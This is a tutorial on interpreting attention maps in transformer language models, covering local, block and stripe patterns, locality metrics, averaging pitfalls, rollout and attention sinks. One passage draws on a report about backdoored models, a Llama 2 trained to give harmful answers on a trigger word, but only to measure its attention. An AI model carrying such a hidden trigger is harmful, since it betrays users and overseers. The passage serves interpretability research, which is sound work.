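# How to read and test local and block patterns in the attention maps of language models

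## What an attention map shows

An attention map is a table of numbers that a language model computes while processing a text. Each row belongs to one piece of the text and shows how much that piece draws on every other piece. Most language models today are transformers, a neural network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. Attention is the part of a transformer that carries information from one piece of the text to another. Researchers usually display the tables as heat maps and look for shapes in them. In trained models, much of the attention falls in a band along the diagonal (each piece draws on its near neighbours), in a stripe at the first piece, or inside square and rectangular blocks.

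### Tokens, layers, heads and the residual stream

A model receives text as tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tokenizer of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability", and the year 1776 into "1" and "776". One head in that model attends from the second fragment back to the first, so some short-range attention only puts a split word back together.

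The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own rule for which tokens take information from which others. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector instead of replacing it, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

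Heads move information between positions, so a vector in the upper layers holds information about more than its own token. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" earlier in the text. An earlier head had written information about Zambia at that "a", and the later head responded to it. A column's label names the token that entered the model at that position, so it is an unreliable guide to what the position contains ten layers later.

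Each head produces its own map for each text. GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 maps for a single sentence. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,920 for the largest StarCoder2 code model.

### How a head computes its weights

A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and so gets three shorter vectors. The query stands for what the position is looking for, the key for what it offers to others, and the value vector for what it passes on when another token attends to it. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula of Vaswani and colleagues is

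Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where d_k is the number of entries in a key. Many newer models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position (RoPE, or rotary position embedding) before they compare them. The other steps stay the same.

The example text is "Dogs bark. Cats sleep.", which has six tokens if each word and each full stop counts as one. The query token is "sleep". The numbers are invented, with d_k = 4 to keep the arithmetic short.

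1. **Scores.** The head takes the dot product of the query with each key: it multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. If the query of "sleep" is (2, 1, 0, 1) and the key of "Cats" is (1, 1, 0, 1), the score is 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 4. Let the scores for all six keys, in text order, be 0, 2, 0, 4, 4 and 6.

2. **Scaling.** The head divides each score by √d_k, here 2, which leaves 0, 1, 0, 2, 2 and 3. Dot products grow with the length of the vectors. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, each product of two entries has variance 1, and the sum of d_k such products has variance d_k. Vaswani and colleagues used keys of 64 entries, so typical scores would be about 8 in size, and dividing by √64 brings them back to about 1. They suspected that without this step the softmax would saturate and training would stall.

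3. **Causal mask.** A model that predicts the next token must not look ahead. The head therefore replaces the score of every later token with minus infinity, which removes the final full stop and its score of 3.

4. **Softmax.** The head raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The exponentials are 1, 2.72, 1, 7.39, 7.39 and 0, they add up to 19.5, and the attention weights come out as 0.05, 0.14, 0.05, 0.38, 0.38 and 0.

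5. **Weighted sum.** The head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results. A last learned matrix converts the sum into a vector that the head adds to the residual stream at "sleep".

Small changes to these steps alter the map a lot. Without the scaling, "Cats" and "sleep" would get 0.46 each and "bark" would drop to 0.06. Without the mask, the final full stop would get about half of the total. The softmax also forces every row to add up to 1, even when no earlier token is useful to the head. This is one common explanation for attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning.

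An attention map leaves out the value vectors, which enter only at the last step. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from is separable from what information it moves. If the value vector of "bark" were ten times as long as that of "Cats", "bark" would contribute more to the output with a weight of 0.14 than "Cats" would with a weight of 0.38.

### Reading a row and a column

Repeating the calculation for the other five query tokens, with scores again invented, fills the grid:

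| Query token (reads) | 1 Dogs | 2 bark | 3 . | 4 Cats | 5 sleep | 6 . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Dogs | 1.00 | | | | | |
| 2 bark | 0.50 | 0.50 | | | | |
| 3 . | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 | | | |
| 4 Cats | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.81 | | |
| 5 sleep | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.38 | |
| 6 . | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The causal mask sets the upper right triangle to zero. Each row shows how much one token attends to itself and to each earlier token. In the row for "sleep", 0.76 of the weight is on the second sentence and 0.24 is on the first. The top row carries no information because the first token can attend only to itself, so its weight is always 1.

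A column shows which tokens read from a given key token, and columns have no fixed total. The column for "Dogs" adds up to 1.80 and the one for the last full stop to 0.36. This doesn't mean "Dogs" is five times as important to this head, because six tokens could read it and only one could read the final stop. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) summarises a column by its average over all rows, which gives 0.30 and 0.06 here and still favours early tokens. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) weights each entry by the length of the vector that the head writes from that token, and corrects for position before comparing texts. When these column profiles are added up over all heads, they agree closely between models for the same document. Across 67 models, the average rank correlation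 between one model and the consensus of the others was 0.87. Such a profile describes which tokens in a text attract attention from a model as a whole, but gives little information about any single head.

Reading a published map correctly depends on knowing which axis holds the query tokens and which holds the key tokens. Maiorca and colleagues index the key token first and the query token second, so in their notation each column adds up to 1 and a token that many others attend to appears as a horizontal line. If the numbers are available, summing the rows and columns identifies the query axis, because the weights for each query token add up to 1.

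### The names of the shapes

On six tokens the basic shapes look like this, with a hash for a high weight and a dot for a low one:

```
band      previous  stripe    block     between   scattered
#         #         #         #         #         #
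##        #.        #.        ##        ##        .#
###       .#.       #..       ###       ###       #..
.###      ..#.      #...      ...#      ###.      ..#.
..###     ...#.     #....     ...##     ###..     .#...
...###    ....#.    #.....    ...###    ###...    ...#..
```

The band is the general local pattern, and its narrowest form is the previous-token line, one step below the main diagonal. Diagonal lines can also show non-local attention. *Guess or Recall* (2025) reports diagonal lines in maps of 64-token samples from the Pythia models where a passage approximately repeats an earlier one. The line's distance from the main diagonal matches the distance between the two passages. The same maps have vertical stripes at line breaks, so stripes can appear at tokens other than the first.

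A causal mask reduces a block within a sentence from a full square to a triangle along the diagonal, which is easy to mistake for a band. The difference shows in the rows at the start of a segment. In the worked example, "Cats" gives a weight of 0.04 to the full stop just before it, whereas a head that attended to neighbouring tokens would have put a large weight there. A block between two segments lies entirely below the diagonal, so it stays rectangular.

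Much of this vocabulary comes from *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva et al., 2019). BERT is a Google model that reads in both directions, without a causal mask, and often receives two sentences at once. Kovaleva and colleagues sorted about 400 of its maps by hand into vertical, diagonal, vertical-plus-diagonal, block and heterogeneous types, then trained an image classifier to label the rest. The vertical stripes came almost entirely from the special tokens that BERT inserts at the start of the input and after each sentence, though the researchers had expected some to mark nouns, verbs or negations.

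*Why Attention Patterns Exist* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, calls stripes "re-access" patterns and diagonals "sequential" patterns. It adds a "seasonal" pattern, which recurs at regular intervals, and classes scattered points as "unpredictable". Scattered points are typical of retrieval heads, which jump across a long text to pick out relevant tokens, so a head with a scattered map can still be useful.

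Shapes can also be measured by counting links. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) keeps only a head's strong links and computes the share that continue one step down the diagonal. In the previous-token sketch above, four of the six marks continue this way, and none do in the stripe. The paper's formula for a "vertical" score pairs links that share a query token and have neighbouring key tokens. These links form a horizontal run in the layout used here, so the choice of axes matters when reading formulas as well as pictures.

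### Learned patterns and imposed ones

The patterns described so far developed during training, in heads that could attend to any earlier token. Designers can also impose a pattern. "Attention Is All You Need" suggested limiting each token to a neighbourhood of r positions to save computation on long texts. For a text of n tokens, the computation per layer then grows with n × r instead of n × n, but moving information across the whole text takes up to about n/r steps.

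An imposed limit and a learned local pattern can look alike in a heat map. Under an imposed limit, the weights outside the permitted region are exactly zero, and the edge of the region doesn't move when the text changes. A learned local pattern normally has a tail, because softmax gives every permitted token some weight, however small. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) describes a GPT-2 head that behaves like a context window, except that its attention fades continuously with distance instead of cutting off. The term "block-sparse attention" is especially ambiguous, because some writers use it for maps in which only certain rectangles carry weight, and others use it for software that computes only those rectangles. In the second case, an engineer chose the blank areas, so they aren't evidence of what the model learned.

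### How the visual study of these maps began

Researchers were drawing heat maps of attention for translation systems by 2015, before the transformer existed. Vaswani and colleagues printed examples from the transformer and thought that many heads followed the structure of sentences. One of them, Llion Jones, built a viewer for models with many heads in 2017. Jesse Vig adapted it to BERT and GPT-2 in 2019 as BertViz, which made it easy to browse the heads of a pretrained model.

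Vig's viewer draws lines instead of a grid. Query tokens are in a column on the left, key tokens are on the right, and thicker lines mean larger weights. The "head view" shows one or more heads of a layer, the "model view" shows thumbnails of all heads, and the "neuron view" breaks a weight down into the entries of the query and key. The same pattern looks different in the two formats. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) describes horizontal stripes for heads in which each token attends to itself, and triangles for heads that attend to the first token. In a grid, the stripes become the main diagonal and the triangles become a vertical stripe.

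In *Deconstructing BERT*, Vig (2019) used the first version of the tool to identify six attention patterns in BERT, including attention to the next word, the previous word, related words in the other sentence of a pair, and the special separator tokens. He based the illustrations on one pair of short sentences about buying strawberries. He compared such pictures to Rorschach tests and rightly cautioned that his readings were preliminary.

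### Two questions for the inspector

Anyone who inspects a map has to settle whether the pattern is really there, and whether it explains what the model does.

A shape seen on one text may disappear on the next, or may appear on any input. To check for the latter, Katzy and colleagues collected maps from StarCoder2 models completing Java code, grouped them by appearance, and then fed the models random tokens. A diagonal pattern still appeared, but the square structures they had found in real code did not, which they take as a hint that the squares mark "meaningful computation". The comparison supports only the weaker conclusion that the squares depend on the input resembling real code. Katzy and colleagues acknowledge that their method identifies patterns but doesn't reveal mechanisms.

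An attention pattern can be real and still mislead a reader about what a head does. Vig and Belinkov measured how often each GPT-2 head links grammatically related words. The head with the highest score, 0.42, also had the attention that changed least from text to text. It attends to the previous token, which in their corpus is grammatically related to the current one 42% of the time. Someone who looked only at the grammar score would have concluded that the head tracks syntax.

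The size of a weight is also an unreliable measure of importance. Sok and colleagues switched off single heads in three recent models and found that switching off those with the strongest stripe at the first token hardly changed accuracy on a multiple-choice test. Researchers have argued since 2019 over how far attention explains a model's individual predictions, but there is some connection on average. For a small Qwen model, Maiorca and colleagues estimated how strongly a slight change to each token's input vector alters the output, and compared this with the token's column profile. The rank correlation was 0.635 when they weighted attention by what each head writes, and 0.534 when they used the attention weights alone.

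## Making the maps and measuring how local they are

A band or block in a displayed attention map can come from the model, the choice of text, averaging, or the way software shrinks and colours a large grid. To tell these apart, an inspector should choose varied texts, extract the map of every head, look at each one before averaging, fix a colour scale, and only then compute numbers.

### Choosing texts and extracting the maps

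Some patterns appear on only one kind of text. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a viewer that gives each head its own panel and plots 200 sentences in it at once. The panels for BERT looked much the same across datasets, except for a group of heads in the later layers that took on a distinct shape only when the input consisted of sentence pairs. Tokens in those heads attended mostly within their own sentence, so a test on single sentences would have missed this block pattern.

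The number of texts needed depends on the question. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) sorts the heads of two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models into local heads and long-range retrieval heads. One long sequence was enough because each head's retrieval score hardly changed between documents. Testing a claim about what a head does with sentences or headings requires more varied texts. Vig and Belinkov measured GPT-2 on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and still cautioned that all of them had the same encyclopaedic style.

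Standard software can return the attention weights along with the model's output. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on AI models with hidden malicious behaviour, describes the steps with the Hugging Face library. The Llama 2 model examined in the report has 32 layers of 32 heads, so one prompt and its reply produce 1,024 maps. Two quick checks catch most extraction errors: every row should add up to 1, and in a model with a causal mask, everything above the diagonal should be zero.

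Researchers who want a map of words have to merge the rows and columns of any word that the tokenizer split. The correct rule is to sum the weights that the fragments receive and average the weights that they give, so that each merged row still sums to 1. Reese and colleagues reverse the rule in their methods, which would make the row for a three-fragment word sum to about 3, but their discussion of the results uses the correct version. Merging also changes what counts as local. If the second half of a word attends to the first half, a previous-token link in the token map becomes a word attending to itself in the word map.

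### How much storage the maps need

The size of a map grows with the square of the length of the text. At 1,000 tokens and 2 bytes per number, a map takes 2 MB, and all 144 maps of GPT-2 small take 288 MB. At 100,000 tokens, a single map has 10 billion entries and takes 20 GB.

*Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) gives the same 20 GB per map and a total of 3.84 TB for Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers of 8 heads. But that makes 272 maps, which at 20 GB each take up 5.44 TB, and 3.84 TB would hold only 192 of them. It is safer to calculate such totals from the number of layers, heads, tokens and bytes per entry than to copy them. With a causal mask, nearly half of the entries are zeros, so storing only the lower triangle reduces the 5.44 TB to about 2.72 TB.

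Fast attention software avoids the problem by never building the whole map. FlashAttention, a widely used example, computes exactly the same output in small blocks. An inspector therefore has to either switch to a slower method that builds the map or take measurements block by block. Every measure defined below can be computed one row at a time, and a single row at 100,000 tokens takes only 200 KB. Rosser and colleagues instead keep only the strongest links.

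### What averaging and shrinking do to a pattern

Averaging over heads can create a band that no single head has. In this sketch, head A attends to the previous token and head B attends to the token two positions back. A hash marks a weight of 1 and a plus sign marks a weight of 0.5.

```
head A    head B    average
#         #         #
#.        #.        #.
.#.       #..       ++.
..#.      .#..      .++.
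...#.     ..#..     ..++.
....#.    ...#..    ...++.
```

The average would look like one head that spreads its attention over two neighbours. Averaging hides patterns just as easily. If one of a layer's 12 heads has a sentence block with weights of 0.25, the block adds only about 0.02 to the average, and a strong stripe from the other heads will hide it.

Averaging attention maps over texts can make a block pattern look like a band. For example, a head might spread its attention evenly over the current sentence, in texts where every sentence has ten tokens but the sentences start at different positions. Two tokens one position apart are in the same sentence 90% of the time, compared with 50% at five positions apart and 0% at ten. The averaged map therefore fades smoothly with distance, like the map of a head that attends more to nearby tokens, even though each individual map has sharp edges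 at the sentence boundaries.

A map with 10,000 rows doesn't fit on a screen. Rosser and colleagues show such maps next to reduced versions in which each cell is the mean of a square of 32 by 32 weights. In the reduced version, a previous-token head appears as a diagonal line of cells with a value of 0.03. A head in which each token attends only to itself looks almost the same, and so does any head whose attention stays within the same block of 32 tokens. A single weight of 1 in an otherwise empty square is averaged down to 0.001 and disappears.

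Plotting software that keeps only every tenth row and column is worse, because it deletes the previous-token line completely. A row number and the number before it can't both be multiples of ten. The line showing tokens attending to themselves survives at full strength. Before drawing a conclusion from a reduced map, the inspector should look at a few hundred tokens along the diagonal at full resolution.

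### Choosing a colour scale

A few very large weights can make the rest of an attention map look blank. To avoid this, Reese and colleagues set the start token's column to zero in their heat maps. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, set the largest value in each row to zero. Both methods make weaker structure visible but hide where most of the attention went, so the caption should give the share of attention removed.

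Rescaling the remaining weights has a stronger effect. Yeh and colleagues' viewer lets the user hide the first token, then scales up the other weights so that they add up to 1 again. If the first token had 0.9 of a row's weight, the viewer now shows a neighbour's weight of 0.05 as 0.5.

Many plotting programs fit the colours to the largest value in each map, so a head whose weights never exceed 0.02 looks as vivid as one with weights of 0.9. A fixed scale from 0 to 1 makes heads comparable, and a second plot on a logarithmic scale can show heads with small weights. The causal mask also distorts the colours. A head with uniform attention gives 0.5 to each token in the second row and 0.01 in the hundredth, so the top left corner looks important. Multiplying each row by its number of unmasked tokens corrects this, and uniform attention then has the value 1 everywhere.

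### Three measures of locality

The first measure is the attention-weighted mean distance between the query token and the key tokens, divided by the length of the text. Suppose the last token of a four-token text gives weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 to tokens at distances of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The mean distance is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.7 tokens, and dividing by 4 gives 0.175. The score for a whole map is the average over its rows.

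The second measure is the share of attention within a window. *BOSCH* (2026), a method for choosing heads that can work with a short context, adds up a head's weights at each distance over a set of texts and divides each sum by the total weight. For a window of W tokens, it then adds the shares from distance 0, which is the query's own token, to distance W − 1. In the example, a window of two tokens holds 0.8 of the weight.

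Entropy, the third measure, describes how widely a row spreads its attention. It is −Σ p log p, where p runs over the weights in the row, and equals 1.09 for the example with natural logarithms. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of readable tokens puts it on a scale from 0, for attention to a single token, to 1, for uniform attention. The example scores 0.79. Entropy ignores position. Reversing the order of the example's weights, which puts the 0.6 on the farthest token, would leave the entropy unchanged but raise the mean distance from 0.7 to 2.3.

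The three measures work best together, as some invented heads show. The figures are for the last row of a 100-token text, with a window of eight tokens:

| Where the head attends | Mean distance ÷ length | Share in window | Entropy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token only | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Last ten tokens, evenly | 0.045 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Own token and first token, half each | 0.495 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
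| All tokens, evenly | 0.495 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| First token only | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

The third and fourth heads have the same mean distance although they do very different things. Attention sinks often cause this, because a moderate weight on a distant token adds more to the mean than a large weight on a nearby one.

Locality scores disagree on real heads too. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) computes eight of these scores per head for a model that runs the same block of layers several times. Two of its heads give 26–29% of their attention to the query's own token and 10–13% to the previous one. Their attention to close neighbours is about 13 times the uniform value, yet the more recent half of the context gets only 52–53% of their attention, almost exactly the uniform value. The paper reasonably calls these heads "partially local". It also found that the eight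 scores vary along only about two independent directions, so a long list of locality scores contains less evidence than its length suggests.

Labels such as "local head" also depend on the cutoff. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in a text over several steps and can attend in both directions. It ranks the heads in each layer by mean distance and calls the lowest quarter local and the highest quarter global. This is a sensible way to compare two groups, but it labels a quarter of the heads in every layer "local" however far they attend, so readers need the distances as well as the labels.

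### What uniform attention would score

A locality score means little until the reader knows what a head with no preference would get. For the mean distance, the answer depends on the mask. Let the text have length 1 and put the query token at position x. Without a causal mask, a share x of the text lies to the left at an average distance of x/2, and a share 1 − x lies to the right at an average distance of (1 − x)/2. The expected distance is

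x²/2 + (1 − x)²/2

The average of x² between 0 and 1 is 1/3, and so is the average of (1 − x)². The score for the whole map is therefore 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. With a causal mask, all the attention goes to the left, so the expected distance is x/2 and its average over all positions is 1/4.

These values apply to whole maps of long texts, while a single row has its own baseline. In the last row of the four-token text, uniform attention would have a mean distance of 1.5 tokens, or 0.375 after division by the text's length, so the example's 0.175 is clearly local. Some researchers instead divide by the number of tokens the query can read, which makes the baseline about 1/2 in every row. A score of 0.3 can be below, near or above uniform attention, depending on the convention used.

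In *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, Wei (2026) applied the measure to a two-layer transformer with 165,953 parameters, trained to recognise valid arithmetic expressions. The scores were between 0.28 and 0.38, a range that includes the 1/3 Wei gives for uniform attention. If the transformer had learned a local method, its maps should have had a band and a score near 0. A local band was a natural guess because Wei had trained a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that react only to their neighbours, on the same task, and both models handled expressions of 1,000 symbols after training on at most 12.

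The scores rule out a narrow band, but they don't show which pattern the heads had instead. The maps had stripes at a few tokens near the start. By the formula above, a stripe one fifth of the way into the text scores 0.34, almost the same as uniform attention. Wei needed the maps to tell the two patterns apart, though measuring entropy would also have worked.

Window shares need a baseline even more, because short texts make every head look local. In a text of 20 tokens with a causal mask, uniform attention puts 75% of its weight within a window of eight tokens, because the early tokens have no tokens outside the window to attend to. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the share is 4.6%. A figure such as "70% of attention is local" could therefore describe either a strongly local head or one that attends uniformly, depending on the length of the text.

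### How common the patterns are

In 2019, Kovaleva and colleagues made an early count of attention maps using their five classes: vertical, diagonal, vertical plus diagonal, block, and heterogeneous (no fixed structure). They fine-tuned BERT-base, which has 144 heads, for seven language tasks and ran it on random examples. Of the maps they labelled by hand, 30% were vertical. Their image classifier reached an F1 score of 0.86 on those maps, where 1 is perfect agreement, and they then used it to sort the maps from up to 1,000 examples per task.

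The heterogeneous share ranged from 32% for a paraphrase task to 61% for a task that compares questions from Quora. The four regular classes made up the remaining 39% to 68%, and Kovaleva and colleagues attribute a large portion of the attention to the first three. They treated the heterogeneous share as an upper limit on the heads that might capture linguistic structure beyond adjacency and separators. But when they searched for heads that link verbs to subjects or pronouns to nouns, the candidates had diagonal maps, much like the previous-token head in GPT-2 that scored highest for grammar. Heads outside the heterogeneous class may therefore carry grammatical links too, so the limit may not hold.

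They also disabled heads by replacing every attention weight with 1/L, where L is the number of tokens. A disabled head still passes on information, but it weights every token equally. Disabling some heads lowered accuracy, but every task had heads that raised accuracy when disabled. The best gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 percentage points, on a task that scores how similar two sentences are, to 1.2 points on the paraphrase task. Disabling the whole first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 points on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On two other inference tasks, disabling a layer lowered accuracy by up to 0.2 points.

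Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that BERT has more heads than it needs and that many of them repeat the same few patterns. The repetition is well supported, but the gains are weaker evidence. The 3.2-point gain on RTE is only about nine answers, because the validation set has 277 examples, and it is the best result from 12 layers tested on those same examples.

Guan, Leng and Li (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, replaced the hand labels with measurements. They described each of the 384 heads in BERT-large by 21 numbers, which measure attention to the query's own token, to four kinds of separator or punctuation mark, and to 16 distance windows. Clustering the heads by these numbers gave four types. About 26% of the heads had diffuse attention, 26% had a diagonal, 34% mixed diffuse attention with stripes, and 13% had mainly stripes. None of the types is a block pattern, but the method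 couldn't have found one because the distance windows don't record whether a sentence ends between two tokens.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports where attention went in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, a more recent model with a causal mask. The measurements cover 102,400 query tokens from 100 passages of 2,048 tokens each. About half of the attention went to the query's own token, the eight tokens before it and two other local bands. One of those bands, 9 to 16 tokens back, received 6.4% of the attention. Function words at least 65 tokens back received 17.3%.

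These shares exclude attention sinks, which the paper defines broadly as the start token, the first 64 positions, line breaks, and any token that receives more than 5% of the attention in its passage. The local share of all attention is therefore lower than half. The census is still consistent with *Full Attention Strikes Back*, which found that most heads in the Qwen3 models relied on local context or sinks and only a minority retrieved information from far away.

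### Are the early layers more local?

Vig and Belinkov's measurements on GPT-2 small support half of the common claim that lower layers attend to nearby tokens and higher layers to distant ones. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) repeats the claim and cites their paper among others.

Vig and Belinkov computed the mean attention distance in tokens for each head. They first excluded attention to the first token of each sentence, which had received 57% of all attention and more than 97% in some heads. Distances were greatest in the deepest layers, as the common view predicts, and shortest in layers 2 to 4, counting from 0. Vig and Belinkov suggest that distances were longer in layers 0 and 1 because many heads there spread their attention widely. Across all heads, distance and entropy had a moderate correlation of 0.61.

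Mean attention distance varied more between individual heads than the layer averages suggest, with a standard deviation of 3.6 tokens. A head in layer 5, in the middle of the model, had the longest mean distance, at 14.2 tokens. Sentences in the corpus averaged 27.7 tokens, so uniform attention would give a mean distance of about 7. This head had a low entropy of 0.41 and concentrated on individual words in repeated phrases, which are often far apart.

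BERT shows something similar. Guan and colleagues found diffuse heads mainly in the first layers and diagonal heads in almost all layers. But Yeh and colleagues found strongly positional heads in early layers, including several in layer 3 that attend to the next token. So early layers can contain the clearest local heads and still have a high average distance.

Reese and colleagues tested the idea on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to give harmful answers when a trigger word appears. On average, each token gave about 5.5% of its attention to itself and about 4% to the previous token, with no clear trend from the first layer to the last. Most heads were below 15%, but many layers had a few heads above 20%. Reese and colleagues concluded that the model learns these two relations equally in all layers.

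This conclusion is too strong for the data. Reese and colleagues call the largest difference between two layers small, at 4 to 5 percentage points, but it is about as large as the averages. They also used one short question about robbing a bank, with and without the trigger word. The question and the longer reply come to about 30 words and punctuation marks. In a text of that length, uniform attention would give about 13% to the query's own word and 10% to the previous one. The measured values are well below both, probably because much of the attention went to the start token, which the formulas for these averages don't remove. The study is evidence that a rise in attention to the immediate neighbour isn't a general feature of early layers. It didn't measure attention to tokens five or ten positions back, so it can't show whether that changes with depth.

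Long-range heads become more common with depth in several quite different models, but an early layer isn't necessarily local. *Full Attention Strikes Back* found that retrieval heads were concentrated in the later layers of both Qwen3 models. *Latest Exact Match Attention* describes a different kind of model, in which each query reads from one earlier token with a matching key or from none. Of the 576 heads in its largest model, 56 never had a match. Most of the others usually read from short distances, and the later layers had more long-range heads.

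### Attention rollout

All the maps so far describe a single layer. By the upper layers, each position holds a mixture of information from many tokens, so a weight no longer corresponds to one word of the input. Attention rollout tries to trace the attention back to the original tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced it in three steps:

1. Average the maps of all heads in a layer to get one matrix W.
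2. Replace W with A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The second term stands for the residual stream, which carries each position's own vector past the attention heads.
3. Multiply the matrices A of all layers, from the last to the first.

Each entry of the product is the sum of the weights of all the routes by which information could have travelled from an input token to a final position. A route's weight is found by multiplying the weights along it.

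The multiplication changes local patterns. Suppose that every layer attends only to the previous token. After two layers, rollout gives a weight of 0.25 to the token itself, 0.5 to the one before it and 0.25 to the one before that. After 12 layers, the peak is six tokens back, with a weight of 0.23, and the token itself has almost no weight. The rollout map has a wide band away from the diagonal, although each layer's own map has a thin line right next to it. Rollout is therefore unsuitable for judging how local a head is.

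Abnar and Zuidema tested the method on a small model with six layers and no causal mask, which predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each input token in turn, recorded how much the prediction changed, and compared the result with the attention. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for the averaged attention weights and 0.71 for rollout. The averaged weights of the first layer reached 0.69, almost as high as rollout in the last layer. A second test used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the sentiment of film reviews, and compared attention with the output's sensitivity to each input token. Both last-layer correlations were weak, at 0.09 for the averaged weights and 0.13 for rollout.

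They also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each input token to a position. It did about as well as rollout on the first test and slightly better on the second. The computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the text's length, compared with the square for rollout, so it is impractical for long inputs.

Abnar and Zuidema warned that a causal mask would bias both methods towards early tokens, and recommended correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. Liang and colleagues found that the problem was serious in Qwen2 and Llama 3 models, where the rollout maps of different texts looked alike, with nearly all the weight on a few unimportant tokens such as the one that marks the start of the text.

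Attention sinks and multiplication together produce this result. Suppose each layer gives 57% of its attention to the first token, which is Vig and Belinkov's average for GPT-2. Accounting for the residual stream halves this, so each layer moves 28.5% of the weight still on other tokens to the first token. Under a causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so no weight moves back. After 12 layers, 0.715¹², or about 2%, of the weight is left for all the other tokens.

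Liang and colleagues responded by splitting rollout into parts. In each layer, information can pass through the attention heads or bypass them, so a model with N layers has 2ᴺ routes. They grouped the routes by how many times they pass through attention, and called each group's average an order-level attention map. The first-order map is the average of all the layers' maps, the second-order map averages the products of all pairs of layers, and so on. Rollout is the weighted sum of all orders, with the middle orders weighted most heavily. In a 12-layer model, only 78 of the 4,096 routes pass through attention once or twice, so these low orders, where Liang and colleagues found the weakest sinks, contribute about 2% of the rollout.

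To test whether the low orders distinguish texts, they trained an image classifier on maps from several models to recognise which text had produced a map, then tested it on a model it hadn't seen. For Qwen2-1.5B, it identified the right text for 27.9% of the rollout maps, 52.6% of the first-order maps and 76.5% of the third-order maps. The best order depends on the purpose. When they trained a parser to recover a sentence's grammar from its map alone, first-order maps did best. For Qwen2-1.5B, the parser linked 64% of words correctly from first-order maps, 55% from third-order maps and 51% from rollout maps. For BERT-base, the figures were 81%, 66% and 46%, in the same order.

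Given these results, low-order maps are a better choice than rollout for comparing texts or models. They can't replace the maps of single heads, though, because a first-order map averages every head in every layer and so may show a band that no single head has, as in the sketch of heads A and B.

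## Separating attention to the first token from local attention

Many heads that attend to nearby tokens also put a large share of their weight on the first token, which can make a local head look long-range. Carelessly removing the first column can also mislead, because it can make a nearly idle head look local. The right correction depends on why heads attend to the first token.

### Why heads attend to the first token

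A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it can't attend to nothing. A head that links pronouns to names, for example, has no pronoun to resolve at a comma. If it spread its weight over the whole text, it would add a blend of irrelevant value vectors to the residual stream. In most trained models, the head can avoid this by attending to the first token, whose value vector is so short that even a weight of 0.99 on it adds almost nothing.

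Vig and Belinkov had already observed the pattern in GPT-2 in 2019, when they excluded the first token from their measurements of attention distance. The name "attention sink" comes from later work on streaming, in which a model reads a text of unlimited length. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, recount how Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues discovered attention sinks. A streaming model saves memory by storing the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. Xiao and colleagues found that this worked until the first few tokens dropped out of storage, when perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text, rose by orders of magnitude. Permanently storing four initial tokens solved the problem, although those tokens had almost no meaning.

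Losing a meaningless first token does so much damage because softmax rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. If the first token had 60% of a row's weight, removing it divides all the other weights by 0.4, so the other tokens contribute 2.5 times as much to the head's output.

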